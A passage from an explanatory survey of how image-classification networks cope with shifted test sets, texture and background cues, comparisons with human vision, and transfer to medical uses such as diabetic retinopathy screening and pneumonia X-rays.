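A different network, DenseNet-121, scored about 2% on the resulting 7,500 photographs. Ordinary networks score at least 90% on normal ImageNet pictures of these classes, and Hendrycks and colleagues estimate that their graduate students would score about 90% on ImageNet-A. The 2% score shows that different networks fail on the same pictures. The filter removed pictures that ResNet-50 had some success with, including 89% of the dragonfly pictures, so the score does not measure how often networks fail in general.

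In 2019, Hendrycks and Dietterich made ImageNet-C by digitally distorting the original validation photographs. *Rethinking Natural Adversarial Examples for Classification Models* (2021) lists 15 types of distortion, including blur, weather effects and digital damage. Each type comes in five strengths. ResNet-50's top-1 accuracy falls from 76% on the clean photographs to an average of about 39% on the distorted ones. Researchers usually report a network's errors as a percentage of AlexNet's on the same distortions, so lower is better. ResNet-50 scored 77% on this measure, and Meta's DINOv2 network scored below 30% in 2023.

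ImageNet-R and ImageNet-Sketch replace photographs with other kinds of pictures. ImageNet-R has 30,000 images from 200 classes, including paintings, cartoons, toys and embroidery. When Hendrycks and colleagues introduced it in 2020, ResNet-50 scored 36% on it, compared with 92% on ordinary photographs of the same classes. Wang and colleagues made ImageNet-Sketch in 2019 by searching the web for "sketch of" and each class name. It has about 50 black-and-white drawings for each of the 1,000 classes. ResNet-101 scores 25% on the drawings, compared with 76% on the validation photographs.

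### Effective robustness

A network that does well on ImageNet will usually also do better on these harder sets than a weaker network. A high score on ObjectNet might therefore mean only that a network is good at ImageNet. In *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification*, Taori and colleagues proposed in 2020 to subtract this expected part. Fit a curve $\beta$ through the results of ordinary networks, so that $\beta(x)$ is the usual accuracy on the shifted set for a network with accuracy $x$ on the standard one. The effective robustness of a network $f$ is

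$$\rho(f) = \text{acc}_{\text{shifted}}(f) - \beta\big(\text{acc}_{\text{standard}}(f)\big)$$

The line for ImageNetV2 can serve as $\beta$. PNASNet scored 82.9% on the original photographs, so its expected score on the new ones is $1.11 \times 82.9 - 20.2 = 71.8\%$. It scored 72.2%, an effective robustness of 0.4 points. PNASNet was among the best networks in the study on ImageNetV2, but its score there was almost exactly what would be expected from its accuracy on the original photographs.

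Recht and colleagues had suggested a simple model of why the results fall on a line. Give each network a skill $s$ and each photograph a difficulty $\tau$, and let the chance of a right answer be $\Phi(s - \tau)$, where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal curve. If the difficulties in a test set are normally distributed with mean $\mu$ and standard deviation $\sigma$, the network's accuracy on the set is

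$$\text{acc} = \Phi\!\left(\frac{s - \mu}{\sqrt{\sigma^2 + 1}}\right)$$

A harder test set has a different $\mu$ and $\sigma$, but the network's skill $s$ is the same. Applying $\Phi^{-1}$ to the accuracies on two sets therefore gives two numbers that both rise in a straight line with $s$, and so with each other. This assumes that the same photographs are difficult for all networks. A network could fall off the line if different photographs were difficult for it.

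In 2020, Taori and colleagues evaluated 204 ImageNet models under 213 test conditions. Most techniques meant to make networks robust gave no effective robustness on photographs that differed naturally from ImageNet's, and success on computer-made distortions like those in ImageNet-C often did not carry over to such photographs. The main exception was training on larger and more varied data, which helped in several cases but left most of the accuracy gap.

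In *Accuracy on the Line* (2021), Miller and colleagues found similar lines for satellite images, wildlife camera photographs, and variants of ImageNet and CIFAR-10. The lines held across networks with different designs, training times and amounts of training data. The correlation was much weaker for some artificial distortions and for a set of tissue images from several hospitals. A better score on a familiar test therefore often goes with a better score on unfamiliar pictures, but researchers have to check this for each new kind of picture.

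### CLIP and the variety of its training data

CLIP was the first model to depart far from the line. Radford and colleagues at OpenAI described it in 2021 in *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision*. They trained it on 400 million pictures from the internet and their accompanying text. One network turns a picture into a list of numbers, and another does the same for a text. Training adjusts both networks so that a picture's numbers are close to those of its own text and far from those of other texts. CLIP can then classify photographs without any labelled ImageNet examples. A user supplies a sentence for each class, such as "a photo of a whippet", and CLIP picks the class whose sentence has the numbers closest to the photograph's.

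The largest CLIP model scored 76.2% on the ImageNet validation set, the same as ResNet-101. The line predicts that a network with this score will get $1.11 \times 76.2 - 20.2 = 64.4\%$ on ImageNetV2. ResNet-101 scored 64.3%. CLIP scored 70.1%, which is 5.7 points above that prediction, so its effective robustness was 5.7 points. PNASNet still scored higher on ImageNetV2, at 72.2%, and would have been the better choice for classifying such photographs.

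CLIP's advantage was far larger on the other sets. The table compares CLIP with ResNet-101 and with CoCa, a Google model that Yu and colleagues introduced in 2022. Like CLIP, CoCa was tested without being trained for the task on ImageNet's labelled photographs.

| Test set | ResNet-101 | CLIP | CoCa |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet validation | 76.2% | 76.2% | 86.3% |
| ImageNetV2 | 64.3% | 70.1% | 80.7% |
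| ImageNet-A | 2.7% | 77.1% | 90.2% |
| ImageNet-R | 37.7% | 88.9% | 96.5% |
| ImageNet-Sketch | 25.2% | 60.2% | 77.6% |
| ObjectNet | 32.6% | 72.3% | 82.7% |

The comparison on ImageNet-A is a little unfair to ResNet-101, because the test consists of pictures that a smaller network of the same design misclassified. The comparisons on ObjectNet and the drawings don't favour CLIP in this way.

CLIP differs from ResNet-101 in several ways, any of which could have caused the gain. It had far more training pictures, from more varied sources. It learned from sentences instead of class labels, its training compared pictures with texts, and it used sentences again when classifying. Fang and colleagues tested these explanations separately in *Data Determines Distributional Robustness in Contrastive Language Image Pre-training (CLIP)* (2022). For one test, they recovered the original Flickr text of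 about 460,000 ImageNet training photographs so that they could train one network on the text and another on the class labels, using the same pictures. Learning from text gave no meaningful gain in effective robustness. They concluded that the variety of the training pictures was the main cause and that the other differences contributed little or nothing.

ImageNet's makers told workers to avoid drawings and paintings, while the internet is full of both. ImageNet-Sketch was therefore a distribution shift for ResNet-101, but much less of one for CLIP, which had very likely trained on many sketches. CLIP's score shows that it recognises sketches, which is useful, but it is weaker evidence that CLIP can handle a kind of picture missing from its training data.

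Further training on ImageNet can also undo some of the advantage. When Radford and colleagues fitted a classifier on top of CLIP using ImageNet's labelled photographs, accuracy on ImageNet rose by 9.2 points to 85.4%, but average accuracy on the shifted sets fell slightly.

### Which gaps have closed

The gaps on ImageNet-A and ImageNet-R have essentially closed. Meta's Perception Encoder, a CLIP-style model, scored 92.6% on ImageNet-A in 2025, slightly above the estimate for graduate students. CoCa scored 96.5% on ImageNet-R in 2022.

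Models may have little left to gain on ImageNet-A. Volkov and colleagues estimate that at least 433 of its 7,500 labels (5.8%) are wrong. They took the pictures on which GPT-5.4 and a SigLIP 2 model gave the same answer, counted how often the label differed from that answer, and subtracted the rate at which such shared answers are wrong on ImageNet. This method assumes that the two models share mistakes no more often on ImageNet-A than on ImageNet, which is doubtful because ImageNet-A's pictures were chosen because they fool networks. The true number of wrong labels could therefore be lower.

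The gap on ObjectNet has narrowed greatly but not closed. Perception Encoder scored 88.2%, compared with 29% for ResNet-152 in 2019 and about 95% for people in the preliminary test. On ImageNet-Sketch, CoCa scored 77.6%, nearly nine points below its score on photographs. Wrong labels probably explain part of this difference, since the same method gives a count of at least 2,861 wrong labels among the 50,889 sketches.

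The gap between ImageNet and ImageNetV2 scores was the smallest of the original gaps, and it has persisted the most. Perception Encoder scored 85.4% on the ImageNet validation set and 80.2% on ImageNetV2, a drop of 5.2 points. If the 2019 line still holds slightly beyond the networks it was fitted to, the expected ImageNetV2 score is 74.6%, which puts the model 5.6 points above the line. This margin, called effective robustness, is almost the same as CLIP's four years earlier, although both scores had risen by about ten points.

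The newest figures, from August 2026, concern drawings, toys and other artificial likenesses within the ImageNet validation set. Volkov and colleagues marked 410 such pictures that have a single valid label and compared each model's accuracy on them with its accuracy on all single-label pictures. EfficientNetV2, trained on ImageNet's labels, scored 9.8 percentage points lower on the artificial likenesses, and DINOv3 scored 7.3 points lower. The drop was about 4 points for the SigLIP models, which were trained on pictures with text, and 2.3 points for GPT-5.4, which is within the margin of error for 410 pictures. But GPT-5.4 started from a lower score, and it named fewer of the artificial likenesses correctly (75.6%) than EfficientNetV2 did (79.0%).

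## Controlled experiments on how networks recognise objects

The new test sets differ from ImageNet in many ways at once, so when a network gives a wrong answer on ObjectNet, for example, researchers can't tell whether the room, the camera angle or the object's position caused the error. In a controlled experiment, they change one feature of the pictures and test people and networks on the same altered versions.

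Most of the experiments that include people come from researchers at the University of Tübingen in Germany, who used much the same design each time. A person sees a picture for a fifth of a second or slightly longer, then a pattern of noise, and clicks on one of 16 everyday categories such as "dog" or "chair", so nobody has to learn 1,000 class names, as Karpathy did. The short viewing time is meant to make the comparison fair. A network like ResNet-50 processes a picture in one pass from the first layer to the last, whereas the brain also sends signals back from later stages to earlier ones. The noise pattern limits this feedback. The researchers turn a network's 1,000 probabilities into 16 by combining the classes that belong to each category.

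### Noise and distortion

*Generalisation in humans and deep neural networks* (Geirhos, Medina Temme and colleagues, 2018) compared people with GoogLeNet, VGG-19 and ResNet-152 on twelve kinds of altered picture. People and networks did about equally well when only the colours changed. People did slightly better when contrast was low and much better when the pictures were blurred, rotated or noisy. ResNet-152 classified almost all pictures with heavy noise as bottles.

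The team then trained 50-layer residual networks on distorted pictures. Each network beat people by a large margin on the distortion it had trained on, so the design could cope with distortion, but training on one distortion rarely helped with another. One network learned to handle salt-and-pepper noise, which turns random pixels black or white. It did no better than chance on uniform noise, which changes every pixel's brightness by a random amount, although the two kinds look much alike to a person. Training on eight other kinds of picture at once did not solve the problem either. Accuracy on the kind of noise left out of training was 11% to 14%, compared with 6% for guessing and over 70% for a network trained on that noise.

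The claim that these networks "surpass people at recognising noisy pictures" would therefore be true only for the kind of noise in their training pictures.

### Shape against texture

A photograph of a cat normally contains both the shape of a cat and the texture of its fur, so a correct answer doesn't show which of them the network used. Geirhos, Michaelis and colleagues (2018), in *ImageNet-trained CNNs are biased towards texture*, separated the two with a program that repaints one picture in the texture of another, producing, for example, a cat with the skin of an elephant. The team made 1,280 such pictures and told human participants that there was no right or wrong answer. It then calculated the share of shape matches among the answers that matched either the shape or the texture.

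| | Shape | Texture |
|---|---|---|
| People | 95.9% | 4.1% |
| AlexNet | 42.9% | 57.1% |
| GoogLeNet | 31.2% | 68.8% |
| ResNet-50 | 22.1% | 77.9% |
| VGG-16 | 17.2% | 82.8% |

The team used only objects and textures that all four networks classified correctly, so the networks' answers were not due to trouble with the original pictures. But the shares leave out answers that matched neither the shape nor the texture, and many of the blended pictures were hard for both people and networks.

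A network can get a surprisingly good ImageNet score from texture alone. BagNet-9, a modified ResNet-50, can use only patches of 9 by 9 pixels, not how distant parts of the picture fit together. Its top-5 accuracy was still 70.0%, close to the 71.8% of the 2010 contest winner. There was already a hint of this in the contest results. For each class, Russakovsky and colleagues took the best result of any entry from 2012 to 2014, and adjusted for how much of the picture the objects filled. Average accuracy was 90.5% for objects without texture and 94.6% for those with a little texture.

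To find out whether the preference came from the network's design or its training, Geirhos and colleagues repainted the ImageNet training photographs in the styles of randomly chosen paintings, so texture no longer predicted the label. A ResNet-50 trained on these pictures gave 81% shape answers, which shows that the design can learn a strong preference for shape from suitable training pictures. This network also handled almost every distortion better, except blur, but its top-5 accuracy on ordinary ImageNet photographs fell from 92.9% to 82.6%. Training on both kinds of picture and then briefly on ImageNet alone removed this loss, with top-1 accuracy of 76.7%, slightly above the usual 76.1%.

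### Backgrounds

The contest's organisers also suspected that backgrounds helped networks recognise objects. Entries did very well at naming huge things such as mosques and boathouses (96.4%) but were much worse at locating them in the picture (73.4%).

In *Noise or Signal* (2020), Xiao, Engstrom and colleagues tested how much networks rely on backgrounds by cutting objects out of ImageNet photographs and pasting them onto other backgrounds. They grouped the photographs into nine broad classes, such as dogs, insects and vehicles. A ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet classified 96.2% of the unaltered pictures correctly. Its accuracy fell to 82.3% when the new background came from a picture of the same class, and to 76.3% when it came from a random class. The first drop probably comes mostly from the cutting and pasting, so the misleading background itself lowered accuracy by about 6 points. It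 lowered accuracy by 13 to 22 points for networks trained only on the nine classes.

Networks trained only on backgrounds, with the objects removed, classified 40% to 50% of pictures correctly, compared with 11% for random guessing. In a harsher test, researchers tried many backgrounds with each object, and for 87.5% of objects they found at least one that made a network name the background's class instead of the object's. This is a worst-case figure, since a single such background was enough for an object to count.

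Networks with higher ImageNet scores tended to lose less accuracy when backgrounds were random. Among those trained on ImageNet, the weakest lost 13.6 points and the most accurate lost 7.8, even though the most accurate could extract more information from a background alone. People also use an object's surroundings to recognise it, as with the barely visible quill that GoogLeNet missed, so doing this isn't a fault in itself.

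### Shortcuts and adversarial examples

A shortcut is a cue that gives the right answer on the test but fails when conditions change. If nearly every training photograph of a cow shows grass, a network can learn to answer "cow" whenever it detects grass, and will then fail on a photograph of a cow on a beach. *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues, 2020) argues that many failures of neural networks are symptoms of one problem, their reliance on shortcuts. It notes that psychologists and teachers see similar problems in animals and students, so shortcut learning may affect anything that learns.

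An ordinary test set cannot reveal that a network relies on a shortcut if the shortcut also works on the test photographs. ImageNet has this problem because the organisers collected its training and test photographs in the same way. Whether a cue counts as a shortcut also depends on how the network is used. The texture of elephant skin is good evidence of an elephant in a wildlife photograph, but not in a shop that sells printed cushions.

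Adversarial examples are pictures slightly altered to make a network fail. In training, a program uses the gradient to find changes to the weights that reduce the error. An attacker can do the same calculation for the pixels to find changes that increase it. Each change can be too small for a person to notice, but together they have a large effect because they all push the network's output the same way. Suppose a single unit computes a weighted sum of the 150,528 numbers in a picture of 224 by 224 pixels, with weights of equal size. The attacker's changes move that sum about $\sqrt{150{,}528} \approx 388$ times as far as random changes of the same size typically would, because random changes mostly cancel out. A network can therefore be very accurate on ordinary photographs and still fail on slightly altered copies of them.

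Training on adversarial examples makes networks harder to attack. Geirhos, Narayanappa and colleagues tested five networks trained this way in *Partial success in closing the gap between human and machine vision* (2021). The stronger this training was, the more the networks relied on shape, as people do, but the worse they coped with random distortions. Rotating the pictures by 90 degrees caused a 50% drop in accuracy.

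### Whether people and networks make the same mistakes

Two systems that each get 90% of pictures right may miss the same pictures or completely different ones. *Beyond accuracy* (Geirhos, Meding and Wichmann, 2020) proposed a measure of this overlap called error consistency. It applies Cohen's kappa, an older statistic for agreement between two raters, to whether each answer was right or wrong.

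Let $c_{\text{obs}}$ be the share of pictures that both systems get right or both get wrong. If their accuracies are $p_1$ and $p_2$ and their errors are unrelated, the expected share is

$$c_{\text{exp}} = p_1 p_2 + (1-p_1)(1-p_2)$$

and error consistency is

$$\kappa = \frac{c_{\text{obs}} - c_{\text{exp}}}{1 - c_{\text{exp}}}$$

A kappa of 1 means the two systems miss exactly the same pictures, and 0 means they agree no more than expected by chance. A value near 0 is evidence that they work differently, but a high value does not prove that they work the same way, because different methods can fail on the same pictures.

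The 2014 human test provides an example. Of the 1,500 photographs, Karpathy and GoogLeNet both got 1,352 right and 30 wrong. Only Karpathy was right on 72, and only GoogLeNet on 46. Their accuracies were therefore 94.9% and 93.2%, and

$$c_{\text{obs}} = \frac{1352 + 30}{1500} = 0.921 \qquad c_{\text{exp}} = 0.949 \times 0.932 + 0.051 \times 0.068 = 0.888$$

$$\kappa = \frac{0.921 - 0.888}{1 - 0.888} \approx 0.30$$

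Russakovsky and colleagues published the counts but not a kappa, so the kappa here is a new calculation, and it uses one person's data. Wrong labels inflate it because they count as errors for both Karpathy and GoogLeNet. Leaving out the five wrong labels that the organisers found lowers it to about 0.26, and later audits suggest there were more. The same calculation for Karpathy and A2, on the 204 photographs they both labelled, gives about 0.23. That figure is very rough because they shared only five errors, but it gives no sign that Karpathy's mistakes were more like another person's than like GoogLeNet's.

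On pictures that combine one object's shape with another's texture, Geirhos and colleagues found an average error consistency (kappa) of 0.33 between two people, 0.07 between a person and ResNet-50, and 0.08 between a person and AlexNet, a network from 2012. CORnet-S, a network with feedback connections that its makers modelled on the brain, had a kappa of 0.07 with people and 0.71 with ResNet-50. Higher ImageNet accuracy went with more human-like errors on silhouettes, but not on these pictures or on line drawings.

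Networks of different designs thus made many of the same mistakes. This partly explains why adding more networks to the contest ensembles soon stopped helping. The 2021 study by Geirhos and colleagues suggests that the networks share mistakes because they learn the same shortcuts from the same data. The team found that two copies of one design trained on different pictures agreed less than two different designs trained on the same pictures.

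That study tested 52 models and 90 people on 17 sets of altered pictures. The best models matched or beat people's accuracy on most of the sets. More training data helped more than any new design. But the models' errors became clearly more like people's on only five sets, including sketches and silhouettes. On the other twelve, more accurate models agreed with people no more than weaker ones.

A low kappa is not necessarily bad when judging AI progress. Karpathy often confused dog breeds, and a network that copied those errors would have a higher kappa but a worse score. Kappa matters more for predicting when a network will fail. If a network's errors are unlike people's, the pictures that people find easy are a poor guide to the ones it will get right.

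### Unequal tests and unequal standards

The psychologist Chaz Firestone argued in 2020 that comparisons like these can confuse performance with competence. According to *On Benchmarking Human-like Intelligence in Machines*, he was concerned that people and machines may take the test under different conditions. *Second-Order Systematicity of Associative Learning* traces the distinction between performance and competence to Noam Chomsky's work on language.

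The choice of pictures can create this kind of inequality. *Five Points to Check when Comparing Visual Perception in Humans and Machines* (Funke, Borowski and colleagues, 2020) discusses a study in which researchers cropped or coarsened photographs until most people could no longer recognise the object. At that point, one more small cut reduced people's success rate by 71 percentage points on average but the programs' by only 14. The researchers concluded that people use features that the programs lack. A later study used pictures at the limit of what a network could recognise, and the network had the larger drop. At least part of the original difference therefore came from using pictures at the limit of what people could recognise.

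In the Tübingen experiments, the networks received every picture at full sharpness, but the human eye and the early stages of vision filter out fine detail, especially when a picture appears for only 200 milliseconds. In *Low-Pass Filtering Improves Behavioral Alignment of Vision Models*, Wolff, Klein and colleagues (2026) blurred the pictures before giving them to OpenCLIP, a public version of CLIP, which they did not retrain. The table gives the results on the 17 sets from 2021. ViT-22B is a very large Google classifier, and Imagen is a picture generator that researchers adapted to classify.

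| | Kappa with people | Shape answers | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 0.43 | 96% | 72% |
| ViT-22B | 0.26 | 87% | 80% |
| Imagen | 0.31 | 99% | 71% |
| OpenCLIP | 0.28 | 60% | 78% |
| OpenCLIP, blurred pictures | 0.37 | 96% | 72% |

Imagen shrinks each picture to 64 by 64 pixels, which may explain why it was so human-like. Other researchers had suggested that the reason was its having learned to generate pictures, but shrinking the pictures in the same way brought OpenCLIP to a kappa of 0.35 and 91% shape answers. Even a standard ResNet-101 gave 80% shape answers on blurred pictures. Networks trained on ImageNet had evidently learned more about shape than the 2018 test suggested, but relied on texture when it was available.

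Firestone's objection therefore explains some of the difference, though probably not all of it. In the 2018 test, people recognised almost all the textures shown on their own, so they could have answered by texture but chose not to. Unequal conditions also do little to explain why a network that performed very well on one kind of noise failed on another.

The philosopher Cameron Buckner makes a related complaint, that critics hold machines to stricter standards than people. For example, an error consistency (kappa) of 0.37 seems low next to a perfect 1, but two people reach only 0.43 with each other on the same pictures. Similarly, it is easy to blame inattention for the 18 classes Karpathy overlooked, but treat a network's odd answers as proof that it doesn't understand what it sees.

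### Large models in 2025 and 2026

Since 2015, the best models have improved most on distorted pictures. Many distortions that once counted as new, such as blur, are common in the web pictures used to train recent models. Li, Klein and colleagues (2025), in *LAION-C*, therefore invented six that are very rare online, including one that rebuilds a picture from small tiles that are themselves photographs. They tested 58 vision models and 19 people, who had 2.5 seconds per picture. The best model was far ahead of the best person on three distortions and about level on the other three, though people did better on the strongest version of one. Choosing the best of 58 models for each distortion favours the models slightly, but not enough to explain the large leads. The general-purpose models GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Pro were also tested and had difficulty with the pictures.

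The preference for texture has weakened too, as the figures for ViT-22B and Imagen show. Changing it doesn't require an enormous model. *Adopting a human developmental visual diet yields robust, shape-based AI vision* (2025) describes networks trained on at most 1.5 million pictures in a way that imitates how children's vision develops. One version came close to the human share of shape answers (about 96% in adults and 90% in four-year-olds), with a modest loss of accuracy. For models that also handle text, *Would you still call this Dax?* (2026) cites evidence that the preference varies with the design, the training and the language input, so a single figure for "AI models" would mean little.

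Agreement between people and models on individual mistakes has changed less. Li and colleagues found kappas between 0 and 0.4, about the same range as for older networks. They concluded that the best models had become more accurate without becoming more human-like, probably by using many cues at once, including backgrounds.

Some tasks that people find fairly easy remain hard for general-purpose models. *GestaltBench* (2026) tests whether models can recognise a larger form that emerges from small local cues. Two people and three models answered the same 60 questions under the same scoring rules. The people averaged 40 correct answers, while Qwen3.7-Plus got 18, GLM-5V-Turbo 17 and GPT-5.5 11. Two people is a very small sample, and stronger models than GPT-5.5 were available when the results appeared in November 2026. The gap also varied across the full set of tasks. People scored 89% on one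 type and the best model 18%, but on another type the best model scored 88% and people 71%. More direct questions helped the models detect the forms, but the models still had trouble recognising them on the hardest tasks.

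## From ImageNet scores to other tasks and to clinics

ImageNet scores matter in practice mainly because developers reuse the scored networks for other tasks, since few people need a program that chooses among ImageNet's 1,000 classes. A hospital, for example, may have only a few thousand labelled scans, too few to train a large network well from random weights. In transfer learning, a developer takes a network already trained on ImageNet, replaces its last layer with a new one that has one output per diagnosis, and continues training on the scans. This can work because the early layers respond to edges and textures, which occur in scans as well as in photographs. The developer can keep the old weights fixed and train only the new layer, or adjust all the weights, which is known as fine-tuning.

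Two studies with an author in common tested whether a model with a better ImageNet score is also a better starting point for other tasks, and they got very different answers. If that were always true, each year's contest would have improved many other systems too.

### Two studies of transfer

Kornblith, Shlens and Le (2018), in *Do Better ImageNet Models Transfer Better?*, compared 16 networks on 12 other datasets, which included pictures of food, birds, cars, pets and textures. The networks' top-1 accuracies on ImageNet ranged from 71.6% to 80.8%. An improvement from 98% to 99% halves the errors, while one from 50% to 51% hardly changes them, so the team converted each accuracy $p$ to log odds before averaging over the 12 datasets:

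$$\text{logit}(p) = \log\frac{p}{1-p}$$

The correlation between a network's ImageNet accuracy and its average on the other datasets was 0.99 with fixed weights and 0.96 with fine-tuning. A correlation of 1 would mean that all the networks fell on a straight line.

The team also trained each network design from random weights on each dataset, to separate the effect of the design from that of the ImageNet weights. The correlation fell to 0.55. It was 0.86 on the larger datasets, but only 0.29 on the seven with fewer than 10,000 examples, which could be due to chance. On some tasks the ImageNet weights hardly helped. On a dataset of car models, for example, the best network scored 93.3% starting from ImageNet weights and 92.7% starting from random ones.

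The 0.99 correlation also depended on Kornblith and colleagues having retrained all 16 networks with the same settings. When they used the published versions and kept the weights fixed, they found no significant correlation, because of four training settings common in Google's Inception networks. These settings changed ImageNet accuracy by less than one point, but they changed accuracy on the other datasets by about as much as swapping the worst of the 16 networks for the best. A developer who picked a published network by its ImageNet score could therefore have chosen badly, although the settings mattered much less with fine-tuning.

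Like ImageNet, all 12 datasets were built from pictures collected from the web, often by searching Flickr or Google. Fang, Kornblith and Schmidt (2023), in *Does progress on ImageNet transfer to real-world datasets?*, instead used six datasets that specialists had put together for a practical purpose. They fine-tuned 19 networks, from AlexNet (56.5% on ImageNet) to recent designs scoring up to 83.4%, and extensively tuned each one's training settings. Networks with higher ImageNet accuracy generally did better over the whole range, but most of this trend disappeared among networks above 70%. The slope in the table is the number of points gained on the task for each extra point on ImageNet, with every task scored from 0 to 100.

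| Task | Correlation | Slope |
|---|---|---|
| Animals in wildlife camera pictures | 0.17 | 0.11 |
| Severity of diabetic eye disease | 0.06 | 0.01 |
| Proteins in microscope images | 0.26 | 0.29 |
| Melanoma, a dangerous skin cancer | 0.44 | 0.05 |
| Diseases of cassava leaves | 0.12 | 0.02 |
| Land use in satellite images | 0.05 | 0.00 |

On four of the six tasks, networks that scored ten points higher on ImageNet scored at most half a point higher on the task. Most of the networks were already above 99% on the satellite images and had little left to gain, but the eye disease task did have room for improvement. Four of the datasets came from contests on the website Kaggle, so Fang and colleagues could compare their networks with the best entries. Even after they added data and other improvements, their 50-layer residual network scored 0.896 on the eye disease contest's measure of agreement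 with clinicians, and the 152-layer one scored 0.890. The winning entry scored 0.936. Varying the colours and angles of the training pictures by itself raised the score by about 0.03, more than any choice between recent designs did.

The difference between the two studies is smaller than it looks from comparing 0.96 with 0.06, because averaging over 12 datasets reduces the effect of chance, while each figure in the table comes from one dataset. But the first study's networks were all above 70% too, so its strong correlation did not come from including weak ones. Fang and colleagues found that neither the number of classes nor the number of training pictures explained the difference. When they ran their own procedure on CIFAR-10, one of the earlier 12 datasets, they found a strong correlation again.

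Their explanation is that the pictures come from different sources. The six practical datasets were further from ImageNet than the earlier 12 on a standard statistical measure of how much two collections of images differ. They suspect that a large enough network trained on enough of the web will do well on any dataset taken from the web, but that this may not help with microscope slides or retinas. Two of the datasets are some evidence against this conjecture. With better ImageNet networks, performance improved most on the protein images, which look nothing like ImageNet, and hardly at all on the cassava leaves, which are ordinary photographs.

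The gains tailed off after VGG, a design from the 2014 contest. The residual networks that took the contest error well below Karpathy's 5.1% came later, in 2015. For most of these six tasks, then, the earlier progress was useful, but the later progress that took networks past the human figure added very little.

### Matching specialists on a test set

Before these studies appeared, *Development and Validation of a Deep Learning Algorithm* (Gulshan, Peng and colleagues, November 2016) described a Google system for detecting diabetic retinopathy, damage to the retina that can cause blindness if not caught early. The team started from an Inception network with ImageNet weights, which made training faster and the result more accurate. They fine-tuned it on 128,175 retinal photographs that 54 ophthalmologists had graded, and averaged the predictions of ten such networks, much as the contest teams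 had done.

Medical tests usually have two scores. Sensitivity is the share of people with the disease whom the test flags, and specificity is the share of people without it whom the test clears. The network outputs a probability, so raising the threshold for a referral lowers sensitivity and raises specificity. At a threshold meant for screening, the system had a sensitivity of 97.5% and a specificity of 93.4% on photographs from American screening sites. At a higher threshold, the figures were 90.3% and 98.1%.

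Only 683 of the 8,788 photographs used to calculate those figures showed disease that needed a referral. At the screening threshold, the system would flag about 666 of them, along with about 535 of the other 8,105, so nearly half of its referrals would be false alarms. That may be acceptable given that it would miss only 17 cases, but it depends on how many specialists are available to see the extra patients.

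The 8,788 were also the photographs that ophthalmologists had judged fully gradable. Another 1,158, or 11.6%, did not meet that standard. In the second test set, from three French hospitals, all but three of the 1,748 photographs were fully gradable.

Two months later, Esteva, Kuprel and colleagues (2017) published *Dermatologist–level classification of skin cancer with deep neural networks*, which cited the ImageNet contest as a case of networks exceeding human performance. They started with the same Inception design, trained to a top-5 accuracy of 93.33% on ImageNet, and fine-tuned it on 129,450 images covering 2,032 skin diseases. In three tests on lesions with biopsy results, the network did better than the average of 21 to 25 dermatologists, and better than most of them individually.

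Each of the three tests used between 111 and 135 images. The team had removed blurred and distant pictures from the test images, and the dermatologists saw only the picture, without the patient's history or the chance to feel the lesion. Esteva and colleagues acknowledged this and called for tests in real clinics. Outsiders could not check the result because, as *Enhanced classifier training to improve precision of a convolutional neural network* points out, the team had not released its data. Dermatologists tend to measure the lesions that worry them, and in 2018 several of the same researchers reported that the network was more likely to call a lesion malignant if there was a ruler in the picture.

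### The retinopathy system in Thailand

Google's retinopathy system was one of the first to go from a test set into ordinary clinics. Thailand had around 4.5 million patients to screen and about 200 retinal specialists, according to MIT Technology Review's *Google's medical AI was super accurate in a lab*. Nurses photographed patients' eyes and sent the pictures to a specialist, whose answer could take ten weeks. The system could in principle give a result in less than ten minutes.

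For *A Human-Centered Evaluation of a Deep Learning System Deployed in Clinics* (2020), Beede, Baylor and colleagues observed and interviewed nurses at 11 clinics over eight months. The nurses were photographing dozens of patients an hour, often in poor light, and the system rejected more than a fifth of the images. Its designers had made it reject images below a certain quality so that it would not miss disease hidden by a blur or a dark patch. Patients whose images were rejected had to see a specialist at another clinic on another day, which was hard for those without a car or time off work. Nurses were annoyed when the system rejected images in which they could see no disease, and some spent time retaking or editing them.

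The system also ran on remote computers. Engadget's *Google admits its diabetic blindness AI fell short in real-life tests* reports that each image took 60 to 90 seconds to upload, and in some clinics the connection was slow or failed. One nurse said patients had been waiting since 6 a.m., but the clinic could screen only ten of them in the first two hours.

None of this lowers accuracy as measured on a test set. If a system rejects a fifth of the pictures and is right about 95% of the rest, it gives a correct answer for only 76 pictures in 100, but its published accuracy is still 95%. Some of the problems were easy to fix. *Healthcare AI systems that put people at the center* (Beede, 2020), by the study's first author, reports that the team changed its rules so that eye specialists reviewed rejected pictures alongside the patient's records before anyone had to travel. When the system worked,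 nurses liked getting an immediate answer.

The system was very accurate. Raumviboonsuk, Nganthavee and colleagues (2022), in *Real-time diabetic retinopathy screening by deep learning*, followed 7,651 patients at nine Thai primary care sites between December 2018 and March 2020. For sight-threatening disease, the system had a sensitivity of 91.4%, compared with 84.8% for the retina specialists who checked each image as a precaution. Specificity was about 95% for both. The network had therefore learned to recognize the disease at least as well as the specialists. The clinics' difficulties had other causes, such as poor lighting, which led to patients losing a day's work.

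Success with one retinopathy system is weak evidence about others. Heydon, Egan and colleagues ran a commercial program on 30,405 English screening visits and found a sensitivity of 95.7% (*Prospective evaluation of an artificial intelligence-enabled algorithm for automated diabetic retinopathy screening*). But when American researchers tested seven algorithms from five companies on pictures from nearly 24,000 veterans, only one did as well as the people who normally screened the veterans (reported in HealthITAnalytics, *Artificial Intelligence Falls Short in Detecting Diabetic Eye Disease*).

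### Chest X-rays and the hospital they came from

A network can also do well on medical test images by using a shortcut, as a study of pneumonia detection showed. Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018), in *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia*, fine-tuned a network with ImageNet weights on chest X-rays from Mount Sinai Hospital in New York and the US National Institutes of Health (NIH). They measured its performance by AUC, the chance that the network gives a higher score to a random X-ray with pneumonia than to a random one without it. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1.

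| X-rays in the test | AUC |
|---|---|
| Mount Sinai and NIH pooled | 0.931 |
| Mount Sinai only | 0.805 |
| NIH only | 0.733 |
| Indiana hospitals, not used in training | 0.815 |

It looks odd that the pooled score is higher than the score at either hospital. The reason is that 34.2% of the Mount Sinai X-rays had a pneumonia label, but only 1.2% of those from NIH did. About 91% of the pneumonia cases therefore came from Mount Sinai, and about 80% of the other X-rays came from NIH. Suppose a program ignores the lungs and gives every Mount Sinai X-ray a higher score than every NIH one. If it scores all X-rays from the same hospital equally, its AUC is the average of those two shares:

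$$\frac{0.91 + 0.80}{2} \approx 0.86$$

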